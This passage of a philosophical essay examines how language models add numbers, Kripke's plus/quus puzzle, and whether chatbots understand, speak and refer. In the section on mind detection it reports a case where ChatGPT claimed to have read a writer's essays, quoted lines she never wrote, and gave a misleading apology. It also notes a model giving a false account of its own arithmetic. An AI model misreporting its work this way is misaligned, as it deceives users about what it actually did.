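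Such explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can help predict an answer without describing how the model reached it. For example, anyone who believed Haiku's explanation that it carried the one would correctly expect it to answer 95.

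### Rules of thumb and dials

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a different method in four other models, Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and the older open models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They replaced the activity of single neurons with activity from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the correct answers, and most of these neurons follow a crude rule. When the problem is 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more probable. It takes many such neurons together to single out 158. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

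Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right. Much of a model's internal activity for a number *a* turned out to be a combination of *a* itself and these quantities:

cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

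Each T is like a dial whose hand goes round once every T steps. Because *a* also moves along a straight line while the hands turn, the numbers lie on a kind of helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with ten steps, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the dial with a hundred steps, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the position of 95.

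Researchers can test whether a model uses the helix by giving it a sum such as 12 + 59 and replacing its activity for 12 with the helix for 36. Such replacements raised GPT-J's score for the new answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when the researchers pasted in all of the real activity for 36. So the helix contains most of the information GPT-J uses about the number. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. They also say that the dials may be one method among several, and that models of other sizes may add differently.

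These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even sums could be described either as following a rule of thumb or as reading the dial with two steps. Haiku's last-digit features would fit either description. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also uses rules of thumb in its account, but says that the account does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

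More recent work extends the dial account to questions that don't look like sums, such as which month comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama adds in base ten, rather than on a dial with twelve steps, and then converts the result into a month. For August, 8 + 6 gives 14, which becomes February. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. This method works better for small numbers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reported that Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% overall when sums went up to 96.

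### The search for a carry

Longer sums are harder because a digit of the answer can depend on columns far to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so the carry into the tens column is 1.5, which rounds down to 1. In longer sums, the columns further to the right also contribute to the carry, each counting a tenth as much as the one to its left.

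The model's estimate of this quantity is noisy, so a true value of 0.98 might come out as 1.01 and make the next digit one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors are concentrated near these thresholds. They could also often read the correct digit from the model's internal activity when the model produced the wrong one. An adder doesn't make this kind of error because its carry is either 0 or 1.

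It is much less clear that any model uses a carry as an adder does. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks, includes a test for a schoolbook carry. The test seemed to find one at first, but the tens digit always changed with the carry in the first examples, so the researchers had probably found the tens digit instead. The test failed completely on random examples.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers published its successive training stages. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activity using probes, and then tried to flip a carry in 64 pairs of problems where exactly one digit of the answer should have changed. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained model, and another never did. In a working adder,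 flipping a carry changes the sum in the predicted way every time. Dalton notes that these failures could be due to the intervention methods rather than the model.

Written carries had a clearer effect. When the fully trained Olmo wrote out its working before it answered, blocking its access to lines about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen lines did. So "carry the 1" can affect a sum if a model writes it before the answer, rather than after it as Haiku did.

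### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. She now meets 36 + 59 for the first time and answers 95. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, imagined a sceptic who asks what makes this the answer that fits what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

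Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic agrees that 36 + 59 is 95, and doubts only that any fact about her makes "plus" stand for addition rather than for quus. She might reply that she learned to add by counting, but then the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". She might instead appeal to her disposition to answer 95, but Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who regularly forgets to carry can still mean addition by "plus".

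An engineer can inspect a calculator's wiring instead of collecting sums, but the wiring doesn't settle whether the calculator adds, either. The adder with the broken wire also does what its wiring makes it do. It computes x + y for sums below 64 and x + y − 64 for the rest, which is a well-defined function too. Even a sound adder can be read in two ways, like the circuit that one engineer called AND and another OR. If we swap which voltage stands for 0 and which for 1, it computes x + y + 1, and 36 and 59 make 96. We can appeal to what the engineers intended, but the sceptic will then ask what *they* meant by "plus".

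Unlike a calculator, a language model has no particular circuit that an engineer intended to add. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a model's finite training text to the finite list of sums in Kripke's example. In one experiment, they spelled out a column-by-column rule for addition and asked models to apply it. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. It showed correct working for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. Barman and colleagues take such drops in accuracy as evidence that models have learned regularities in their training data and not the rule.

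That may be true of these models, but Kripke's problem is different. Even if a model scored 100% at 35 digits, that wouldn't settle what it would do at 36. And a person who gets lost in a 35-digit sum may still mean addition. The sceptic's argument applies equally to the calculator, the model and the person, so it can't show that people mean addition while machines don't.

Kripke's own answer was that 36 plus 59 is 95 because a community of people accepts that answer and corrects those who say otherwise. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also looks for the solution in the norms of a shared language. Barman and colleagues think this favours people, because other speakers keep correcting them, whereas a model under test faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. But developers correct models too, at least during training. The community's practice makes 95 the right answer for anyone or anything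 that does the sum. It doesn't follow that everything that gives the right answer takes part in the practice, since a repairer also corrects the calculator by fixing the broken wire.

### A model with a calculator

Assistants that can use a calculator or run code often don't work out sums inside the network. If someone writes that she had 36 eggs and bought 59 more, the network turns this into 36 + 59 for the tool to add, then puts the result into a sentence. With a pocket calculator, the user has to do both of these steps.

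Because the model uses a calculator in this arrangement, it is odd to call the model just a bigger calculator. But using a calculator doesn't show that the model speaks, since a spreadsheet also passes numbers to a routine that adds them, and people don't conclude from this that spreadsheets speak.

A calculator can even be part of the model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a way to build an exact arithmetic circuit into a model's weights without training. Two small models with the circuit reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy on six-digit problems. Engineers fixed the rule for this part of the network, as they do for an adder, and it would be strange if that made the rest of the model more or less of a speaker.

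The chips that run a language model are full of adders, and they perform billions of additions to produce "95", none of which needs to be 36 + 59. So the model and the calculator do the same kind of thing at the level of the chip, but they add 36 and 59 by different methods. This counts against the claim that a model is only a larger calculator, but it doesn't show that a model speaks, because two rulers, an abacus and a binary adder also add 36 and 59 by very different methods and none of them speaks.

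## The argument from ordinary conversation to a full speaker

Someone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and reads "Paris" will probably say that it answered her question, without first consulting a theory of meaning or studying how the network works. Cappelen and Dever think she is right, and that her ordinary description is enough to start an argument which concludes that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans".

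Their first premise is that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They treat this as a simple observation, along with others like it. For example, if ChatGPT names John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference* and a user objects that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and thanks the user. Their second premise is a set of links from one ability to another:

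- Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine.
- Whatever gives reliable, correct answers to many questions on a topic knows something about the topic.
- Whatever knows something also believes it.
- Whatever answers questions performs speech acts, which are a kind of action.
- Whatever acts has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
- Whatever can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

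Anyone who grants the first premise and all of the links has to grant that ChatGPT believes things, wants things and acts on purpose.

Cappelen and Dever offer the links as evidence, not definitions. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could end up in the same position. Similarly, they argue that the Chinese Room and Blockhead show only that conversation could be misleading evidence of a mind, which we already knew. A sceptic needs to identify something that people have and the imagined machine lacks, show that a mind needs it, and show that language models lack it too.

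They leave out consciousness because they find it too hard and doubt that the word refers to any single thing. They also point out that research on animal minds makes progress without deciding which animals are conscious. They don't claim that ChatGPT's mind is exactly like ours, since it presumably never gets hungry. Leaving out consciousness makes the argument more manageable, but some philosophers hold that believing something or meaning it requires consciousness. If they are right, nobody can rely on the links without first knowing whether models are conscious.

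### Frogs and Mandarin

Cappelen and Dever think it is almost always a bad idea to start with a theory of what understanding is and then check whether a language model fits it, as many philosophers would. They call this approach "the Reverse". A biologist who wants to learn about frogs finds some and studies them, without first working out whether genes, ancestry, habitat or breeding makes something a frog. Similarly, to find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Linguists still don't know the full grammar of any human language, so if we needed the theory first, we could never find out what Nora speaks.

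Nora's case differs from a chatbot's because nobody doubts that she speaks some language. The Mandarin speakers only have to find out whether Mandarin is one of hers. They may need to rule out that she has memorised a phrasebook, but not that she has never meant anything by her words. The frog example has a different limit. People could find frogs long before anyone knew about genes, but they also counted whales as fish, and they needed a better theory of animals to correct this. Cappelen and Dever accept that a later theory may overturn some of the observations it started from, but they think the observations deserve our trust until then.

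Proponents of the argument also compare speaking with walking. Anyone who watches a humanoid robot cross a room can see that it walks and conclude that walking doesn't require muscles. This inference works because walking is just moving in a certain way. Pain is different, since an actor can show every sign of it without feeling any. The two sides disagree about whether answering a question is more like walking or more like being in pain, and watching more conversations seems unlikely to settle that. Millière and Buckner trace the wider dispute about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so it may be impossible to avoid theory for long.

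### Loose talk and make-believe

People often say things about machines that they don't mean literally. Someone whose lawnmower won't start may say it is feeling uncooperative, and a sceptic can claim that "ChatGPT answered my question" is loose talk of the same sort. Cappelen and Dever offer several tests for whether a remark is loose talk.

One test is whether speakers back down when challenged. If someone says that her refrigerator is angry with her and a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, she will explain that she only meant that the ice machine keeps turning off. Proponents of the argument think that someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add that the instructions were very detailed.

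They also try adding "roughly" or "exactly". People use "an hour" loosely, so dinner can be ready in roughly or exactly an hour. But "Claude roughly answered my question", said of Anthropic's assistant, can only mean that the answer was slightly off the point, not that Claude did something resembling answering.

We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question. Simon is a person, so we have no reason to speak loosely about him. If "answered" were loose for ChatGPT, a single use of the word would have to be both loose and literal. Finally, loose talk normally has a precise version that the speaker could have used instead, and proponents of this argument think people have no such version of "Claude answered my question".

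Another sceptical view, attributed to Mallory (2023), is that users are playing a game of make-believe. If children at a pretend tea party use leaves as teacups and the wind blows one away, a guest has lost her teacup. The children didn't choose this, but it follows from the rules of their game. Similarly, if users pretend that whatever text appears is something Claude has said, they can be surprised by what Claude "says" and even learn from it.

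Cappelen and Dever reply that people would know if they were pretending. Pretending also takes effort, so people stop after a while. People who are pretending can also change the rules as they go. If a stick breaks in a pretend sword fight, children can decide that the sword has broken or carry on as if it were whole, but users never decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about Hitchcock films.

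### "My calculator told me it is 95"

People also readily say that a calculator told them something, but few think it is a full linguistic agent. So a test that supports the argument for ChatGPT should give a different result for calculators. The results below are judgments about what sounds natural in English, and other speakers may disagree with some of them.

| Test | "My refrigerator is angry with me" | "My calculator told me it is 95" | "ChatGPT told me it is 95" |
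|---|---|---|---|
| Do speakers take it back when challenged? | Yes | Some would | Mostly not |
| Can we add "roughly" or "exactly" to the verb? | No | No | No |
| Can we add a person ("Simon and ...")? | Only as a joke | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a precise version? | Yes: "The ice machine keeps turning off" | Yes: "It showed 95" | Perhaps: "It produced the text '95'" |

The "roughly" test fails to show that people mean "Claude answered my question" literally. "Claude roughly answered my question" sounds odd, but "My refrigerator is roughly angry with me" sounds at least as odd, and nobody means literally that a refrigerator is angry. "Roughly" goes with measurements such as hours and heights, so when it doesn't fit, this shows only that the speaker isn't measuring anything.

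The test with Simon separates the refrigerator from ChatGPT, but it groups the calculator with ChatGPT. "Simon and my calculator both told me it was 95" is a normal thing to say after checking a sum twice.

The results of the challenge are harder to interpret. If a friend asks "Did your calculator really tell you that?", some people will say "Well, it showed 95", but others will say "Yes, I did it twice", because they take the friend to be asking whether the result is right. Cappelen and Dever's examples have the same ambiguity. They imagine someone who says ChatGPT found the error in his code and, when challenged, insists that it pointed out the exact line. He may only be confirming that the error was there. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, note that people regularly describe mechanical processes this way, as in "the test found" or "a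 search found". A doctor who says a blood test found antibodies won't take it back, even though she doesn't think the test was looking for them.

Reading a calculator also doesn't count as pretence under these tests. People who read 95 off a display aren't playing a game, and they don't feel free to decide that it means 12.

Cappelen and Dever could accept that calculators literally tell people things. But if telling someone the result counts as answering, a calculator reliably answers many arithmetic questions correctly. By the links they draw between answering, knowing and believing, it would then know some arithmetic and have beliefs about it. It is more natural to conclude that "tell" has a literal sense that doesn't require a speaker, as when a clock tells the time. People can then say literally that ChatGPT told them the way from Heathrow without implying that it speaks.

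The verb "understand" separates ChatGPT from a calculator better. "My calculator understood my question" sounds like a joke, and most people would take it back at once, whereas "ChatGPT understood my question" sounds normal, especially if the question was badly worded. This is some evidence that people literally credit ChatGPT with understanding, though they could be wrong.

### How well people detect minds

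Cappelen and Dever argue that people are right because humans are excellent at telling things with minds from things without. People hardly ever treat a refrigerator as if it had a mind or another person as if he had none, and if pressed, they would put the success rate well above 99%. Huge numbers of users judge that chatbots say and believe things, so on this argument there is a great deal of good evidence that chatbots do both.

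There is less data on what people judge than this suggests. Cappelen and Dever cite Cheng and colleagues (2024), who measured how often writers described technology in human terms in more than 600,000 papers from a preprint archive, 55,000 papers on computational linguistics and over 13,000 news articles. Such descriptions were becoming more common, and were most common in papers about language models. But this is evidence about how people write. A researcher may write that a model "knows" something without judging that it literally does, just as a doctor may say that a test "found" something.

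They also cite a 2023 survey of US adults by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, in which 19.8% thought that AIs were sentient and 10.5% thought that ChatGPT was. Sentience is the capacity to feel, so nearly everyone surveyed could still think that ChatGPT answers questions. But the figures suggest that people disagree about the minds of chatbots more than they do about those of refrigerators, and people who disagree can't all be right. Both studies predate most of the chatbots people use now.

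Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, draw a more modest conclusion from the same habit. They think that, unless other evidence overturns them, ordinary attributions give us a reason to credit models with states that may not require much of a system, such as beliefs and desires. They urge more caution about conscious experience and admit that everyone who thinks language models have minds may be mistaken.

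People have overestimated chatbots before. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple rules to the user's own sentences. He reported that users felt as if they were talking to a sympathetic person, and Douglas Hofstadter later called this tendency the ELIZA effect. Cappelen and Dever reply that such illusions don't last. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was dealing with ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of the program's sentences and asked to talk in person. People have had much longer conversations with language models, and the impression of talking to someone hasn't worn off.

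Stone and Stojnić discuss a case from 2025 that took longer to unravel. The writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one "a stunning piece". When she became suspicious, it insisted that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. It hadn't retrieved any of the essays. It then apologised and said that it could usually read posts on one of the websites but not on the other, which wrongly implied that it had read some of her essays.

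This is a problem if we treat what we notice in a conversation as plain observation. Someone who saw only the first few messages could easily have reported that ChatGPT was reading the essays and judging them. The apology looked like a model acknowledging its mistake, which is one of the things Cappelen and Dever say we can observe, but the explanation that came with it was false. None of this shows that ChatGPT has no mind, because a lazy human assistant could have behaved the same way.

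The 99% has a further problem. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a person. Someone who could detect sensible conversation but not minds would have been right almost every time about which of her correspondents had minds. Our good record therefore doesn't show which of the two we detect, and language models could have one without the other. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that something could mimic a mind, but they don't think the mere possibility deserves much attention. With language models it is more than a mere possibility, because engineers trained them on what people write, so we should expect their text to sound like a person's whether or not they have minds.

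Explaining a model's behavior by its training casts more doubt on some abilities than on others. Grzankowski and colleagues think that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why a model produces such descriptions, so we need not suppose that it has the experiences. But if training on examples of reasoning explains how a model came to reason, that gives us no grounds to deny that it reasons.

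### Denying a link

A critic can also grant that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that anything follows about its knowledge or intentions. Cappelen and Dever call this critic an atomist. In their example, Adam agrees that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They object that we find out what people know by asking them, as teachers do in exams, and that Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently. They add that if Claude doesn't know the answer, its success looks like an unexplained fluke, and Adam has no basis for relying on it next time.

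The calculator is a counterexample to that last point. Its successes aren't flukes, and people rely on it for the next sum without deciding whether it knows any arithmetic, because they know that engineers built it to add. Adam could likewise explain Claude's successes by saying that it learned to predict text in training, but that would hardly help him predict which questions Claude will get right. It would help him more to say that Claude knows a lot about geography.

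Stone and Stojnić think that an answer can be meaningful without an intention behind it. They agree that Claude's sentence about Madrid has its ordinary meaning and is true, but they think that this requires very little of Claude. In one of their examples, a doctor writes a text for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, although he never meant to give her any. The example shows that we can't always tell from the words what the speaker intended. It doesn't show that words can be meaningful when nobody intends anything, because the doctor did intend to tell somebody something.

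*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) casts doubt on all of these links. It draws on research into the inner workings of models to question whether everything a system can do with a subject comes from a single understanding of it. It compares a model to a jury that works in relay, where each panel leaves notes for the others on a shared table and the verdict doesn't directly express any one understanding of the case. A person who answers correctly can usually explain the answer and act on it too, so we can infer one ability from another. The inference is weaker if a model's abilities come from separate processes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly and then gave a false account of how it had done so.

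The links can also be used to argue against the conclusion. If answering requires intentions and models have none, then models don't answer questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that it depends on which evidence is stronger. Suppose that whoever killed Jones must own a gun, and that Smith is the suspect. If Smith has signed a confession, we should conclude that he owns a gun. If the case against him is weak and a careful search turns up no gun, we should wonder whether he is innocent. Cappelen and Dever think the evidence that ChatGPT answers questions is strong enough to justify crediting it with whatever answering requires. But the calculator and Guinzburg's essays suggest that this evidence is more like an eyewitness report than a signed confession. We should take it seriously, but direct evidence about a model's intentions could overturn it.

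### Failure and success

Models' mistakes also threaten the first premise. When someone asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it credited a Dave Yeates with walking from Dover to Calais at low tide in about five hours. Asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it explained why this was impossible. In a test of planning with coloured blocks, an early OpenAI model produced a workable plan in 1% of cases, compared with 78% for people.

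Cappelen and Dever say that inferring a missing ability from such failures commits the performance–existence fallacy. They consider three ways to defend the inference: the errors might be too frequent, too wild, or made in cases that are too easy.

On the frequency of errors, they point out that the next version did better with the blocks, so a verdict based on a low score may not last. Wild errors may have an explanation too. The question about the Channel presupposes that someone has walked across, so a system with a strong tendency to give people what they ask for would have to make something up. A task that is easy for people may also be hard for a model, and Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its mistake is more like one caused by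 poor eyesight than by poor thinking.

These are good reasons not to conclude much from a single failure, but "fallacy" is too strong. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor should suspect that she has memorised his questions. Her failures are evidence that she can't do arithmetic, because they suggest that memorisation better explains her successes. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that there is probably some level of performance below which we can't take claims to an ability seriously.

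They also need good performance to be evidence of an ability. If they count every success and explain away every failure, nothing could count against their view. They accept some limits, such as the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by stamping his hoof but was actually stopping when his trainer's posture changed. They compare him with an imaginary Clever Mathematician, who writes on the blackboard and uses his audience's reactions to decide what to write next. He can prove new theorems this way and build on them, so they conclude that he really does mathematics. They think language models are more like him than like the horse, because what the models can do is so varied and so sensitive to detail.

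This argument is convincing for abilities that consist in getting results. Anything that reliably proves new theorems can do mathematics, and the same goes for translating texts or planning journeys. But linguistic agency also requires that the speech acts be one's own, which even perfect performance doesn't guarantee. A court interpreter who says "I did not take the money" may choose every word well and understand them all, but the defendant, not the interpreter, has denied the theft.

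## Whether the words have meaning and reference

When a court interpreter says "I did not take the money", the sentence means the same in English as it would if the defendant had said it. Philosophers call this its linguistic meaning, as distinct from speaker meaning, which is what a person is trying to get across by saying something. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green gives the example of a neighbour who looks at a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful". She is referring to the wolfhound, even though her words refer to deerhounds.

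Names work the same way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Peano was, and it replies "Peano was an Italian mathematician". We can ask whether the word "Peano" in this reply refers to Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, and whether the model is referring to him. The word could refer to Peano even if the model doesn't. Philosophers who argue about whether a model's output is meaningful are mostly arguing about the word.

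### Form without meaning

Nobody can learn a language from scratch using only a dictionary written in that language, because every definition leads to more words. Stevan Harnad called this the grounding problem in 1990, and a model trained only on text seems to face it too. The model may learn that "Peano" tends to occur near "axioms" and "arithmetic", which are also words.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a similar idea to argue that language models can't learn meaning. They took meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and claimed that nobody could learn this relation from form alone. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on two English speakers through an undersea cable. The octopus becomes good at predicting how one speaker will reply to the other. But it has never seen anything they talk about,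 so it couldn't pick out the object a word refers to if it were shown several.

Cappelen and Dever think this is an absurd standard. Most people who have heard of Peano couldn't pick him out of a row of photographs, but they can still talk about him. Bender and Koller could answer that these people can apply at least some of their words to things in front of them, while the octopus can't apply any. That is a better argument, though it has less force now than in 2020, because many current models are also trained on images.

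A more basic problem is that the example concerns what the octopus can learn, and it doesn't follow that the words it sends are meaningless. If the octopus cut the cable and sent one of the speakers "Peano was Italian", in words it had picked up from the other, she could look this up and find it was true. Green sees a similar gap in the later paper in which Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model's text has no meaning because there is no communicative intent behind it, but a lack of intent only rules out speaker meaning.

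Cappelen and Dever also reject the grounding problem as a case of the Reverse, because it involves starting with a theory of what connects words to things and then checking whether language models fit it. People knew they could use "Paris" to talk about Paris long before anyone had such a theory, and every theory since has been controversial. Cappelen and Dever think we can likewise observe that ChatGPT talks about Paris, so it must meet whatever condition the right theory sets. They add that billions of real conversations are much stronger evidence than a few theorists' reactions to a thought experiment about an octopus.

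They are right that we should be surer of the facts about reference than of any theory of it, but it isn't clear which facts we observe when we use a chatbot. Stone and Stojnić discuss a column by the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two awkward dates. It gave him almost a dozen names, all belonging to real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. This is good evidence that the names referred to camps, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was referring to them, because a printed directory would have passed the same test. A determined sceptic will add that Klein himself connected the names to the camps. To answer this objection, we need some account of how a model's words could refer to anything.

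### Inheriting a name

On the most popular account, Saul Kripke's, a name refers to someone because people gave it to that person and then passed it on from speaker to speaker. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this account to language models, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) adapts one of their examples. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she tells her maths teacher. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Lucy has said something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel, although her only belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. So her word refers to Peano because of where she got it, whatever she believes about him.

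Mandelkern and Linzen think a model may be in Lucy's position, because it learned "Peano" from text by people who used the name to refer to Peano. Bender and Koller say that models receive only forms, but these forms have a history of meaningful use, and on Kripke's account this history gives a name its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen add the condition that the model must count as part of the linguistic community.

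Lucy's case is also a problem for another reply to Bender and Koller. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they have no obvious referent. That may be right for such words, but it doesn't work well for names. If relations to other concepts settled whom Lucy's "Peano" refers to, it would refer to Gödel.

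Kripke also held that whoever picks up a name must *intend* to use it for the same person as before. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she isn't talking about the emperor when she calls the aardvark. It is unclear whether models can have this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that only a very slight intention would be needed, something like a general intention to take part in the language. They admit that they have no clear argument that models have it, but they see no clear argument that models can't.

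Other philosophers try to do without the intention. As Millière and Buckner report, Steffen Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can take the intention's place, because engineers build models to continue the patterns in past usage. Koch also considers a weaker version of Kripke's condition, on which people who use a name only have to *lack* any intention to use it differently. A model without intentions would meet this condition automatically. Green objects that if someone talked about "Obama" and then told us she hadn't intended to refer to anybody, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to Obama. We might well doubt that *she* had referred to him, but her word could still do so. If a student mumbles "Peano" in her sleep the night before an exam, she is still mumbling Peano's name.

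Jessica Pepp (2025) goes further than Koch and holds that purely mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. The aardvark example is consistent with her view, because it shows only that a new intention can break the link between a name and its bearer, not that the link needs an intention to continue.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection in post-training instead. They think that training a network on people's preferences could give its internal states the function of carrying information about the world, since people prefer true answers. They doubt that training it to predict text could do this. If we applied their theory to words, a base model and an assistant made from it might both produce "Peano was an Italian mathematician", but only the assistant's sentence would be about Peano, although both learned the name from the same text. That result is odd, so the theory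 is more plausible as an account of what goes on inside the network than of what its words refer to.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy can refer to Peano without knowing anything about him. But they think she can do this only because she has certain attitudes, and that models lack them. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about what they mean.
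2. Language models can't plausibly have such intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call what she said false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently. Similarly, whether "There is something in the boot" is about a car or footwear depends on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English.

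They then extend this to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to tie a particular use of it to English. They say that in people, implicit attitudes make that connection. Neither Sita nor a child needs to think about the conventions of English. It is enough that Sita has concepts that correspond to the words she knows and explain what she says.

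Several observations about language models are meant to support the second premise. The program that cuts text into tokens often ignores the boundaries between meaningful units. The same type of network can also learn from data on proteins or brain scans, so it seems to have no information that its numbers stand for words. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes there, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a network also encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside the network could determine which kind the word means.

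The claim about "bat" is the weakest step in the argument, because it is true only until attention mixes in information from the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". During training, the network has to predict words like "serve" and "tennis" after some occurrences and "din" and "banging" after others. The numbers for the two kinds of occurrence therefore become more different, until they reliably help to predict the right words. They cite two studies of BERT as strong evidence that language models distinguish the senses of words in this way. BERT, a Google model from 2018, fills gaps in a text instead of holding conversations, but the mechanism is the same in later models.

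In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They claim there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. But the network has already processed a question about flying mammals by the time it processes "bat", so we should expect the numbers it uses to represent the word to reflect that question.

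Hattiangadi and Schoubye also defend their view by arguing that any set of numbers can be interpreted in endless ways. That is true, but so can patterns of firing neurons, as Kripke's sceptic about "plus" could point out. If this doesn't stop Sita from having concepts, it is unclear why it should stop a model from having something similar. Their requirement is undemanding so that children can meet it, but this makes it harder to show that models fail it. A model would go some way towards meeting it by having an internal state that differs between the two kinds of bat and affects which words the model produces. Only experiments can show whether models have states that deserve to be called intentions.

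"Peano" is ambiguous too, since a crater on the Moon has the same name. Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021 that a name refers to whatever is the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that different things can share a name. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what the model has stored under "Muhammad", then on Cappelen and Dever's theory the message is about the boxer. This objection is good if a model stores everything about a name in one place, but much weaker if the model's processing separates one Muhammad from another, or the man Peano from the crater.

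### Words without intentions

Stone and Stojnić take a different route. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots produce is meaningful.
- Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots' output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots have intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, even in human conversation.

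Stone and Stojnić point to slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae*, but says "Rats belong to the family *Felidae*" instead. She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Psychologists who study speech explain that a concept activates an entry in a mental dictionary, along with related entries, and the speaker says the word whose entry is most active. Stone and Stojnić think that this entry determines which word someone has used, and that the entry's history determines what the word means. For example, "racket" in the sense of sports equipment goes back to Arabic, while the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

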